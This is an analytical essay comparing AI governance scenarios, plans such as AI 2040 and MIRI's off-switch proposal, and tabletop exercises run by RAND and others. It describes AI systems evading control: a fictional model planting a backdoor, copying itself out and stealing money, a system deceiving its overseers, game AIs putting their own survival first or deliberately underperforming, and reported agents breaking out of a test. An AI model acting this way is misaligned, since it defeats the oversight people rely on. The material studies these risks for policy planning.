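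AI 2040 has no complete answer. It expects outside researchers to notice problems that regulators miss, since research is public, and it calls for the Consortium to slow down whenever it is unsure that a model is safe. But in the commenter's story, everyone can see the mistake and nobody considers it important enough to fight over, so publicity would do little to help.

Another gap is how governments themselves would behave. Inspectors need physical access to datacenters, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that this would let a government read nearly everything people ask an AI. The plan guarantees full privacy for only 100,000 H100s' worth of use worldwide and partial privacy for another 100 million, and leaves 100 billion with no such guarantee. The same author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies have advanced AI and the public knows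 less about them. The author also said Plan A would still work with far more private use.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Friedman also complains that AI 2040 assumes away political conflicts, which it does openly for the United States. The defense is that a recommendation does not have to be likely, and that governments sometimes do what seemed impossible shortly before. Mowshowitz points to the response to Covid, as Aschenbrenner did. Alexander wants the plan ready before such a crisis, as a minimum standard for judging what politicians propose.

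Covid is a good example of speed but a poor example of cooperation, since countries mostly closed their borders and acted alone. It gives more support to C+ than to Plan A. The AI Futures Project has itself moved in that direction. In August 2026, it wrote that Washington might do better to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, as Hamamoto describes. It suggested four possible rules:

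- a temporary pause on more capable models, including those that companies use only internally
- a minimum share of compute for outside customers, perhaps 70%, and for published safety work, perhaps 25%
- a limit on AI that does AI research, such as allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

The group argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and leaked algorithms. If so, the first step doesn't need China's consent, and American officials lose one of their main reasons for refusing to slow down alone. Kokotajlo asked the Senate subcommittee for something similar, saying that the leading companies use about half their compute for AI research and should use closer to 10%.

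The prediction that Beijing would consent needs better support. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that this would convince a confident, rising power that it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history. China already makes more electricity, batteries and industrial robots than the United States. The author who replied conceded that the case for China's consent would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal. So the plan works best when China is far enough behind to be afraid but close enough to worry Washington.

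The terms raise the same problem. The United States gets 35% of the world's compute and robots, China gets 20%, and the other countries share 45%. Mowshowitz reports the view that China would accept equality in AI but never a treaty that made American superiority permanent, while Americans would insist on staying ahead. If both are true, there may be no terms that both countries would sign. Mowshowitz answers that the gains from a deal would be enormous and that peace treaties often include concessions that looked impossible until someone made them. Some treaties have included such concessions, but that doesn't show that this one would.

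Another critic noticed that AI 2040 gives the president, Congress and the American companies separate interests but treats China as one actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people richer could still leave Xi and his circle with much less power over the population. One reply was that Xi would lose far more if the United States reached superintelligence first. That reply again depends on Xi believing that superintelligence is coming and that China will lose the race to it.

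### The missing takeover

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought AI 2040 had overlooked the most likely response, a government takeover of the AI companies. By 2028 in the story, voters are angry about AI and distrust its chief executives, and both candidates are competing to sound tough, so nationalization would be the simplest promise to make. The reader also doubted that any government would sign a treaty on superintelligence while leaving it in private hands.

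The only government takeover in AI 2040 is in Plan B, which puts the main companies' staff and compute into a project that the president controls, and combines this with sabotage. A president could also take over the companies and then race, negotiate with China or shut them down, but AI 2040 does not include those scenarios.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney's forecasters and experts thought outright nationalization unlikely, which supports leaving it out. But they gave government-led projects of every kind a combined 34% chance, which is higher than the odds any AI 2040 author gave Plan A.

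The omission also affects Plan A. Its third principle requires dozens of companies in many countries to reach the same level, and publication works partly because rivals have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. If a candidate won in 2028 by promising to seize the companies, the new president would enter the 2029 negotiations with a single state project. Carrying out Plan A would then mean breaking up that project and publishing its secrets.

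## Parallel futures without probabilities

The AI Futures Project estimated how well most of its plans in *AI 2040* would work. Three other groups describe several possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. Researchers at MIRI compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The Centre for Future Generations and the British government have each written five scenarios for policymakers to plan with.

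### Four government responses

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, organize about 400 research questions around four paths. The two, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, believe the present course has an unacceptably high chance of ending in human extinction. They rate each path by its risk of four disasters: AI taking control from humans, terrorists or others misusing AI, war between great powers, and lasting entrenchment of a dictatorship or bad values.

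The first path is light regulation, which was roughly the situation in 2025. The US government buys AI from companies and may help them with security, but chief executives and boards decide what to build. This alarms China less than a military project would, and it might spread power among more developers, although Barnett and Scher are unsure that it would. They see three ways it could end well:

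- American developers gain a military advantage so large that the United States can impose controls on everyone else's AI.
- Defensive technology improves until hostile AI can do little harm.
- The United States and China monitor each other's projects and slowly raise the capabilities of their AI together, much as in Plan A of *AI 2040*.

All three endings require alignment to be fairly easy. The defensive ending also requires a defense against every dangerous weapon, and Barnett and Scher expect biological weapons to be much easier to make than to stop. They object to the third ending because nobody can yet reliably tell a misaligned model from a safe one, so a treaty cannot ban misaligned AI while letting other AI advance. Plan A partly avoids this problem by capping the capability of every model, but governments still have to tell safe models from misaligned ones each time they raise the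 cap.

Light regulation fails mainly because it does not last. Companies will build systems that could help design new weapons, and governments will then step in. The governments' choice among the other paths therefore matters most.

In a US national project, the government takes increasing control of American AI development, keeps advanced AI from China and from terrorists, and races to build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher base this path partly on Aschenbrenner's essays. The goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that no other country could resist, which the United States would use to shut down rival projects. They list seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order in which they would occur:

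1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or hostile states get hold of dangerous AI.
3. Rivals sabotage the project or go to war over it.
4. Progress stalls because the project lacks compute or because automated research brings too little improvement.
5. The AI is misaligned and humans lose control of it.
6. Superintelligence does not bring a decisive advantage, for example because it cannot prevent an enemy from retaliating with nuclear weapons.
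7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or leaders decide that the steps needed to secure the world are politically impossible.

Any one of these would defeat the project. Barnett and Scher worry most about misalignment because safety problems take time to notice and solve, and a government project in a race would solve only the easiest ones.

They would like such a project to be able to change course. Washington could halt one project more easily than several competing companies, and the project's staff could switch to developing technology to enforce a worldwide halt. But its leaders would first have to recognize the danger of an AI that might be very good at seeming safe, and then give up power.

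Barnett and Scher prefer the path that leads to an international halt. They want governments to build an "off switch" now, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to find and stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build it without committing to use it. The halt could proceed in three stages. Governments would first contain any emergency, such as an escaped AI, then pause development for months or years, and finally agree to a moratorium that might last decades. Development would resume once researchers had good reason to believe it would not cause a catastrophe. With a long enough lead, the United States could pause alone and use the time to negotiate, which would also show China that it takes the danger seriously enough to make a sacrifice. With a short lead, the two countries would have to stop together.

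Like Plan A, the halt depends on governments' ability to find and monitor AI chips. This would become harder if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run, or if more countries learned to make the chips. The halt must also survive changes of government, which Barnett and Scher say would take something stronger than the nuclear deal with Iran. They expect persuading the key decision-makers to be the hardest part. They cite two precedents, the treaty against biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They concede that the technologies in such cases usually had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI would already be extremely useful to economies and armies when governments had to stop it.

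They rate the paths as follows, including the path of mutual sabotage:

| Path | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad values or dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The table makes the halt look better than it should because the halt's low risk ratings assume that it holds, while the national project's high ratings include what happens if the project goes wrong. Barnett and Scher mention the difficulty of achieving a halt only as a separate drawback. A halt that one country secretly broke might also carry a high risk of war, and they leave open how governments should respond to violations. The ratings support the claim that a working halt is safer than a race, but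 showing that attempting a halt is safer would also require an estimate of its chance of working. The AI Futures Project expects the similar Plan S in *AI 2040* to collapse within a decade or so.

Their preference rests mainly on the belief that alignment is hard and may take decades to solve. If so, it makes little difference whether an American or a Chinese project reaches superintelligence first, since neither country would control it. Barnett and Scher say this is one of the assumptions that would change their plans if it were wrong. They argue that even people who doubt alignment is that hard should want an off switch, because governments could also use the switch against terrorists and other security threats. That is a good argument for tracking chips but a much weaker one for a decades-long moratorium.

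### Deterrence by sabotage

The remaining path resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed the idea. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. As Barnett and Scher describe it, each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dangerous AI. The sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to corrupting the rival's models, and finally to destroying datacenters or chip factories. If the threats are credible, both countries keep their AI below the dangerous level without a formal agreement.

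In *AI 2027* and in Plan B of *AI 2040*, the United States sabotages China to stay ahead. Here the same hostile acts, or just the threat of them, would slow both countries down.

Deterrence requires each country to know which activities would provoke an attack and to be able to see whether its rival is engaged in them. It must have both the means and the will to attack, and the damage must outweigh what the rival would gain by continuing. The attack must also come in time. Barnett and Scher compare the time needed to detect and stop a project with the *breakout time*, which is how long a country would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Suppose that breakout takes six months, and that a rival needs two months to notice and one to attack. The attack would come three months before breakout. If automated research cuts the breakout time to two months, the attack would come a month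 too late.

Security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for a rival government to see what is happening and interfere. Governments can probably detect a training run that uses many thousands of chips, but they might miss a smaller amount of further training that makes an existing model dangerous. Sabotage may also stop working after the first few attempts, as each country learns to defend itself.

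The historical examples are American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb project, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear program. They show that governments sabotage weapons projects, but not that the threat of sabotage makes a rival give up. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Iran and Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons when the sabotage began, though North Korea may have, and none of the three could threaten the United States as China can. Barnett and Scher note that destroying datacenters would be a dramatic escalation and ask whether leaders would do it.

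Barnett and Scher suggest using treaties to make the standoff more stable. An arrangement like the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over one another's territory to watch for military activity, could make AI projects more visible. Countries could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling datacenters and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. But these measures require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace, and the result would look a lot like the off switch. Misalignment would remain a danger even in a stable standoff, since companies or governments might still rush to build superintelligence for economic gain. Barnett and Scher say they are very unsure whether this path is likely or how stable it would be.

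### Do governments cause the difference?

MIRI defines its four paths by what governments do, while the five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* start from the technology. They differ in whether progress is fast because AI automates research or levels off, and in whether one dominant developer or many competing ones build the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. Government decisions matter most in three of the scenarios, Arms race, Diplomacy and Big AI.

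In Arms race, the leading American company shows the National Security Council in late 2026 that its model can independently find unknown flaws in widely used software. The president fears that China will overtake the United States and secretly brings the three leading companies into a government project. China finds out, merges its companies' efforts and steals American models in early 2027. An American cyberattack in February 2028 sets the Chinese project back only a month. In July, China's president proposes that both countries pause military AI and links the offer to Taiwan. Washington refuses because nobody could verify the pause.

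The scenario splits on China's next move. In one ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan, automated command systems retaliate within seconds, and each country strikes the other's datacenters. In the other, the Chinese navy blockades the island, and Beijing threatens nuclear action unless the United States stops its secret AI work. The American president gives in, and both countries pause some military AI programs while outside auditors monitor their datacenters. Both endings follow the same technology and the same American refusal, so here government decisions cause the difference. In *AI 2027*, only the American reaction varies.

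Diplomacy begins with almost the same technology. In both scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations assumes that compute in the largest training run initially grows 3.25-fold a year and that AI automates research at the same pace until 2027. But in Diplomacy, defense officials do not know what the companies' internal models can do, and neither country starts a large project. Governments become alarmed when an AI acts by itself. In late 2027, a user tells a model called Nova to make quick money trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds a back door it had planted earlier in its developer's systems, copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before the company and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down. The president soon asks companies to pause releases, and participants at a summit in Washington agree to fund alignment research.

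Comparing the two scenarios suggests that it matters which danger officials notice first. A model that finds software flaws looks like a weapon they need before China gets it, while one that escapes looks like a problem both countries share. This is plausible, but the scenarios are not evidence for it, because the reactions are built into their starting assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations lists a crisis that sparks international cooperation among the assumptions of Diplomacy, and a shared belief in AI's military importance among those of Arms race.

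Even in Diplomacy, governments do not stop AI development. In February 2029, a cautious company announces that it cannot safely release its newest model. The filters that screen users' requests catch 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The company asks for a ban that would also cover models used only inside companies. Neither the American nor the Chinese president will risk falling behind, so they agree only to stop companies from releasing more capable models to the public, which each country can easily check that the other is doing.

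Both endings start from the same agreement and diverge on a technical result. In one, researchers learn to tell with high accuracy when a model is being deceptive, and dozens of countries later sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI. In the other, new models stop reasoning in text that people can read, and alignment research falls behind, partly because the agreement leaves outside scientists without access to the models they are trying to make safe. In 2031 of that second ending, a new president lets AI researchers run in secure government datacenters, and Beijing does the same within days.

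In Big AI, the government's reaction strengthens a few American companies. Deepfakes of the president made with freely downloadable models, along with lobbying by AI executives, lead the White House to restrict such models in early 2027. In one ending, the order in effect bans the release of large ones. Europe requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company becomes a serious competitor. In the other, the order also forbids cloud providers abroad from hosting the training of such models, and Washington threatens tighter controls on chip exports. The European Union responds by enforcing its technology laws more strictly, and American companies begin to pause their services there. The order's wider reach and the lack of a strong European alternative both help cause the second ending, but they change together, so readers cannot tell which matters more.

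Britain's set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), mostly describes the world in 2030, so it rarely shows who decided what. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test their policies against each scenario, but it covers what the United States and China do.

In two of its scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of the tasks of a person who works remotely. In both, the US government steers the leading companies through various policy levers without taking full ownership (soft nationalization). The office scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on six scales. On international cooperation, Augmented Growth scores 5 and Transformation Economy scores 1. On security, which covers both misuse and loss of control, they score 5 and 4. Cooperation therefore seems to make little difference to safety at this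 level of AI, because safety in both scenarios comes mostly from technical research. Cooperation in Augmented Growth is also partly a response to dangerous incidents, since allies agree on safety standards only after they occur. The larger differences are economic, as two American companies dominate in Transformation Economy and AI takes many more jobs.

In the Take-Off scenario, government behavior matters more. The leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership, and China has nationalized its AI industry. The US government gets the most advanced systems first, the other Five Eyes intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. A leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss this and other signs of misalignment, partly because of the race and partly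 because the system is deceiving them. None of the five scenarios combines AI this capable with close international cooperation, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the danger comes from the race.

Governments can also slow AI without meaning to. In the office's Open Frontier scenario, international conflict disrupts the chip supply, and AI progress slows after 2028. The Centre for Future Generations likewise expects compute to grow more slowly in the ending where China invades Taiwan. Neither slowdown leads to more careful development. In Open Frontier, investors cut back on safety research, and some AI systems escape control.

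### How the authors chose their futures

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could affect major policy decisions and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It dropped a public backlash, defined as more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to shut down AI progress, because it would act mainly through other factors, such as a treaty. Two of the nine concern government reactions: whether the United States and China both launch projects worth more than $10 billion to outpace each other, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, sign a binding agreement that restricts advanced AI. None covers whether a government slows down its own companies without a treaty, which is the choice the committee faces in *AI 2027*.

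The Centre for Future Generations also used judgment to decide which combinations to keep. It ruled out a government arms race unless AI can at least triple the pace of AI research, reasoning that AI would otherwise not become enough of a national security priority. Yet in its own Arms race story, the president launches the American project about a year before AI agents speed up research dramatically. Officials might also race because they merely expect such AI, as Aschenbrenner's argument implies.

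It left out some plausible futures, such as worlds in which powerful free models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The stated reason was that misuse matters more to policymakers, not that such worlds are unlikely. The number of scenarios with a given feature therefore doesn't show how likely that feature is.

Similar scenarios do not always confirm one another. The Centre for Future Generations' Arms race scenario and *AI 2027* both have China steal an American model in early 2027 and gather its researchers at a site near a large power plant. The similarity may owe a lot to shared sources, since the centre consulted 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, and drew on the compute estimates behind *AI 2027*. The centre's staff had first assumed that state-backed rivalry would end in open conflict, but they added an ending with an uneasy truce after experts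 suggested that governments might act with more restraint.

The Government Office for Science used a similar method. For its first set of scenarios, created in 2023 with more than 70 experts, it took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each and removed the implausible combinations, which left 13 of 32. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set has six uncertainties because the office separated job losses from AI adoption. The office added Augmented Growth, the only scenario in which countries cooperate closely, partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Its inclusion is therefore little indication of whether the office expects close cooperation.

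The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it, without being told which was more probable. The Government Office for Science treated likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says nobody can resolve by "collecting more data or calculating probabilities." It also says that its scenarios overlap and that the real future will contain parts of each.

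The five scenarios overlap, which is a good reason not to divide 100% probability among them. Forecasters can still estimate the chance of a particular event in them, such as the leading American companies merging into a government partnership by 2030. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked experts and forecasters for similar estimates.

Barnett and Scher do not explain why they leave out numbers, but they do give a rough order of likelihood. They think light regulation is likely in the short term, that Washington may well move on to a national project, and that a halt is not politically feasible for now. They say they chose to focus on the halt by weighing how likely each path is against how much research on it could reduce the danger. That calculation needs at least a rough probability for each path. Because they do not state these probabilities, a reader who disagrees with their choice cannot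 tell whether the disagreement is about the odds or the value of the research.

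## Tabletop exercises as evidence about officials

These scenarios mostly rely on their writers' own judgment about what officials would do. In a *tabletop exercise*, other people play the parts of governments, companies and sometimes AIs, and decide how to respond to a crisis that a facilitator presents. Three groups have run many of these games about advanced AI: the AI Futures Project, the makers of a game called Intelligence Rising, and RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy.

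### The games behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 exercises while working on *AI 2027* and collected comments from more than 100 people. They say the exercises informed the story, along with trends in AI progress, expert comments and experience at OpenAI.

The group also runs games based on the published story. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes one with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played the chief of staff, and a single person represented everyone who works on AI safety. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and a whole game can last more than six hours. Adler played the AI and rolled dice at the start to set its values. The AI he got was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

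The game takes its pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, and dice determine the AI's values, so the players mainly decide how people react. This makes the game suitable for exploring the question that the story settles with a 6–4 vote. It would help to know how often players raced, slowed down, nationalized the companies or made a deal, but *AI 2027* gives only the number of games. The public accounts of outcomes come mostly from individual players, some of whom may not reveal who else took part.

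In one game, the Trump administration took over the leading American AI company. The AI player then refused to work on more capable AI until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington whose players included former officials. The AI went rogue so openly that the players got the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They switched it off around the world and still lost. The shutdown took a few months, by which time a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had shut down every other AI that might have been able to fight it. The president in the 2026 variant of *AI 2027* avoids that mistake by keeping Elara-3 running.

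The Washington players ordered a shutdown, which is evidence that people with government experience might do so after an obvious warning. They stopped before acting out their defeat and largely agreed that the escaped AI would probably outmaneuver everyone, so the defeat is only evidence of what they believed about superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project has also varied which government is cautious. In a game resembling Plan A of *AI 2040*, the American government was far more competent and more worried about AI than the designers expect, and it led an international pause. Even economic partners of China such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support China's counterproposal, and the humans won easily. In another game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities and found both extinction and American dominance unacceptable, while the other players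 behaved as they expected the real actors to. The AIs won easily because China had nothing to offer an American government that was winning and did not fear an AI takeover.

Each result comes from a single game, and Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Even so, the two games support one assumption of *AI 2040*, that a deal is much easier to reach if Washington proposes it, though they don't show whether it would.

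Treating its games as evidence has already misled the group once. It defended Agent-4's failure to prepare for a shutdown partly because no AI player had done so, and Kokotajlo later conceded the point. Adler points out that a person playing a superintelligence will probably make worse plans than a real one would. An easy win against a human player is therefore weak evidence that a government's plan would work.

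### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is older than the *AI 2027* games. By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes the usual format, in which four teams represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. The creators also built an online version but find in-person games more instructive.

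TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports on a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

The American team's decision is some evidence of what people in that position might do, and it resembles the export controls that Washington imposed in 2022. But the higher risk of invasion came from the people running the game. Players who hear that a move has brought war closer may be more careful in the next round, so what looks like the players' own caution can reflect the designers' beliefs about China.

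The facilitators' published lessons have a similar weakness, since they come largely from the facilitators' reflections on their own games. Some of the 43 games also took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and few players in those games would have felt much urgency about AI.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's tabletop exercises come closest to testing officials. Rich Girven, who works on the program, reported in autumn 2025 that it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

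*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players hear about a crisis, question an expert, discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and agree on advice for the president. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse. RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics has barely changed.

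Of the four steps of a government reaction, tabletop exercises provide the most evidence about noticing a danger and deciding what to do. They also show which instruments are missing. They provide little evidence about the effects of a decision, because a session ends before the players can see them.

By spring 2026, RAND's European branch had run tabletop exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each session. In the game, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account. The president in *AI 2027* has the same problem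 in August 2027, when only OpenBrain can say whether its AIs are loyal.

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack that takes over vehicles, drones and robots and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible, and in all four sessions their advice depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare to confront China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack.

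The Centre for Future Generations assumed something similar when it had governments race after an AI found software flaws and cooperate after an AI escaped. RAND's players reached that pattern through their own discussion, which is better evidence, although the designers had made attribution one of the questions for the first turn. The finding also suggests a danger that is mostly missing from the main scenarios, which is that an AI that wanted to prevent cooperation could make its attack look Chinese.

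Another scenario comes closer to the choice between a race and a slowdown. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked Washington for help. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

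This fits the scenarios well, since Aschenbrenner's government races because it believes in a decisive advantage. But much of the outcome seems to have depended on what the players already believed. Predd and colleagues describe both camps in their takeaways but don't say how many players were in each, and those numbers would mostly reflect whom RAND invited.

In Europe, the state had funded and praised the company that made FlowGPT, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. No branch of *AI 2027* gives Washington quite this problem, but a government that had merged its AI companies into one national project would face a severe version of it.

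Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a wide scale, or even knew which ones to shut down. They wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and switching them off, and said the government did not have one. Many noted that the experts able to analyze a rogue model work for private companies. By contrast, the president in the 2026 variant of *AI 2027* orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, and the company does it. That is much easier than finding copies that have already spread, which the Washington players also failed to do.

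*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and experts responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, but did not agree on restrictions. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Officials might treat an AI disaster mainly as a failure of public health, whereas many forecasts assume that a disaster would create the political will for a slowdown.

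In RAND's four scenarios, players face an attack, a pandemic, a crime wave or a foreign program. The committee in *AI 2027* instead has ambiguous evidence that a model is misaligned, before the model has visibly harmed anyone. RAND's crises are easier to explain to a cabinet, so if officials hesitate over them, they would probably hesitate longer over measurements of a model's internals.

### Why the games cannot supply frequencies

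Games are good at revealing moves and pressures that a single writer would miss. In one game, an AI kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming, and the other players assumed it was misaligned. Its player revealed afterward that the AI had been aligned all along and was trying to ensure a smooth transition. The committee in *AI 2027* also treats deliberate underperformance as a sign of misalignment, and nobody in the story raises the innocent explanation from this game.

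In the "Optimal China" game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's datacenters. Each month of Taiwan's chip production then made up a larger share of the remaining compute, which made the island even more valuable. In *AI 2040*, the threat to destroy datacenters is supposed to keep the peace. If a deal collapsed and both countries carried out that threat, the same effect might give them a stronger reason to fight over chip factories.

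One game is enough to show that such a move is possible. Estimating how often real governments would make it requires games with realistic players, rules and incentives, and these games differ from reality in several ways.

RAND's players differed from a real cabinet. Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, and analysts filled the other 33. The third session had one person with government experience among 12 players, and only the fourth consisted entirely of such people. RAND first recruited officials whose offices dealt with AI, then added others through recommendations and expressions of interest. A real cabinet would include people who had barely thought about AI, so it would probably take longer to understand the crisis than RAND's players did. RAND also asks players to represent the interests of an office without imitating anyone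 who has held it. That is sensible for planning, but it leaves out the actual president's personality, on which several scenarios depend.

The designers influence the results. They choose the crisis and write the options. Smith and colleagues made small changes to both between sessions, so the four sessions were not exact repeats. In the AI Futures Project's games, one person has to decide quickly what happens after each move. A player who had tried that game and a 90-minute alternative felt that both depended too much on how fast the game master could improvise. The two games about a pause suggest that changing the starting assumptions can reverse the outcome. If a group ran the American version 20 times and the Chinese version five times, humans might win 80% of the games, but that figure would result from how many times the group ran each version.

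RAND's exercise lasts two hours, a plausible length for one meeting of the Principals Committee, but it leaves out what happens between meetings, when lawyers raise objections, companies lobby and departments argue over responsibility. The AI Futures Project compresses a few months into half an hour. Both formats probably make governments look quicker and more united than they are, which matters most for a slowdown because it needs every step to succeed.

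Players also face no real consequences for their decisions. The Washington players could turn off the world's AI without causing a recession or losing an election, so games probably overstate how readily leaders would accept a shutdown. Players can launch missiles without killing anyone, so games may overstate escalation too. Nobody knows which error is larger. The European officials' reluctance to act against their national champion is more convincing because they were reluctant even though they risked nothing by acting.

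The argument for these games is that no other method requires people to make the decisions themselves. People answering a survey don't have to respond to an opponent, and a scenario writer controls every side. In a game, the person playing China can refuse a deal that an American writer finds generous. Smith and colleagues argue that games help when analysts do not yet know which factors matter or how they are related. They also expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, which makes rehearsing crises worthwhile.

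Girven describes the goal of the games as "not prediction but preparedness", but Kokotajlo and colleagues used theirs to help write a forecast, which requires more of the method. Their games can support the claim that a committee might vote either way, but they cannot show that the votes would be close. Assigning probabilities to the branches needs other evidence.

The most useful results for a forecaster are comparisons within a game, such as how advice changed with the suspected attacker, because a bias that affects all the players equally distorts these comparisons less than it distorts a count of outcomes. Real cases could test whether officials behave the same way, but RAND's first scenarios offer little chance of that, since RAND set the Robot Insurgency in late 2025 and early 2026 and no such attack occurred.

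## The assumed reactions compared with law and events

Officials also had real alarms to react to in 2026. In June the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two advanced models. In July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked outside companies. By September the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for limits on their own work. These events can test the scenarios in ways that games cannot, because the officials had real power and something to lose.

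The main scenarios assume the following. The last two come from the Centre for Future Generations. The delay is how long the reaction postpones more advanced AI.

| Scenario | Trigger | Who decides | Instrument | Delay | Role of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Frightening demonstrations, probably a spy scandal | Unnamed officials, with Congress paying | Contracts or a "voluntary" merger | None planned | Rival to beat |
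| *AI 2027*, race ending | Leaked memo on Agent-4 | Committee of ten | Amended defense contract | None | Offers a treaty, which the president refuses |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same memo | The committee, then the president | Contract, then Defense Production Act | About four months | Reason to start racing again |
| 2026 variant of *AI 2027* | Hospital deaths, then suspicion of Agent-4 | President | Shutdown order, Defense Production Act, treaty | Up to a year's ban | Steals Agent-4, later signs the treaty |
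| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Visible disruption and the 2028 election | New president | Treaty with inspections | About ten years | Treaty partner |
| Arms race | Model that finds software flaws | President | Secret government project | None before the final crisis | Proposes a pause, then moves on Taiwan |
| Diplomacy | Model that escapes and steals money | President and a summit | Requests to companies, later a limit on releases | Public releases only | Accepts the same limit |

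Most of these scenarios assume that officials learn of dangerous capabilities in time, that the US government can tighten its control through contracts or emergency powers, that fear of China outweighs evidence about safety, and that public alarm changes policy. The more hopeful ones also assume that rivals can agree to slow down. One administration made nearly all the American decisions in 2025 and 2026, so events in those years can show that an assumption failed once, but they are weak evidence about how another president would behave.

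### Whether officials learn in time

In *AI 2027*, officials hear early about the models' hacking ability but learn only from a leak that Agent-4 may be misaligned.

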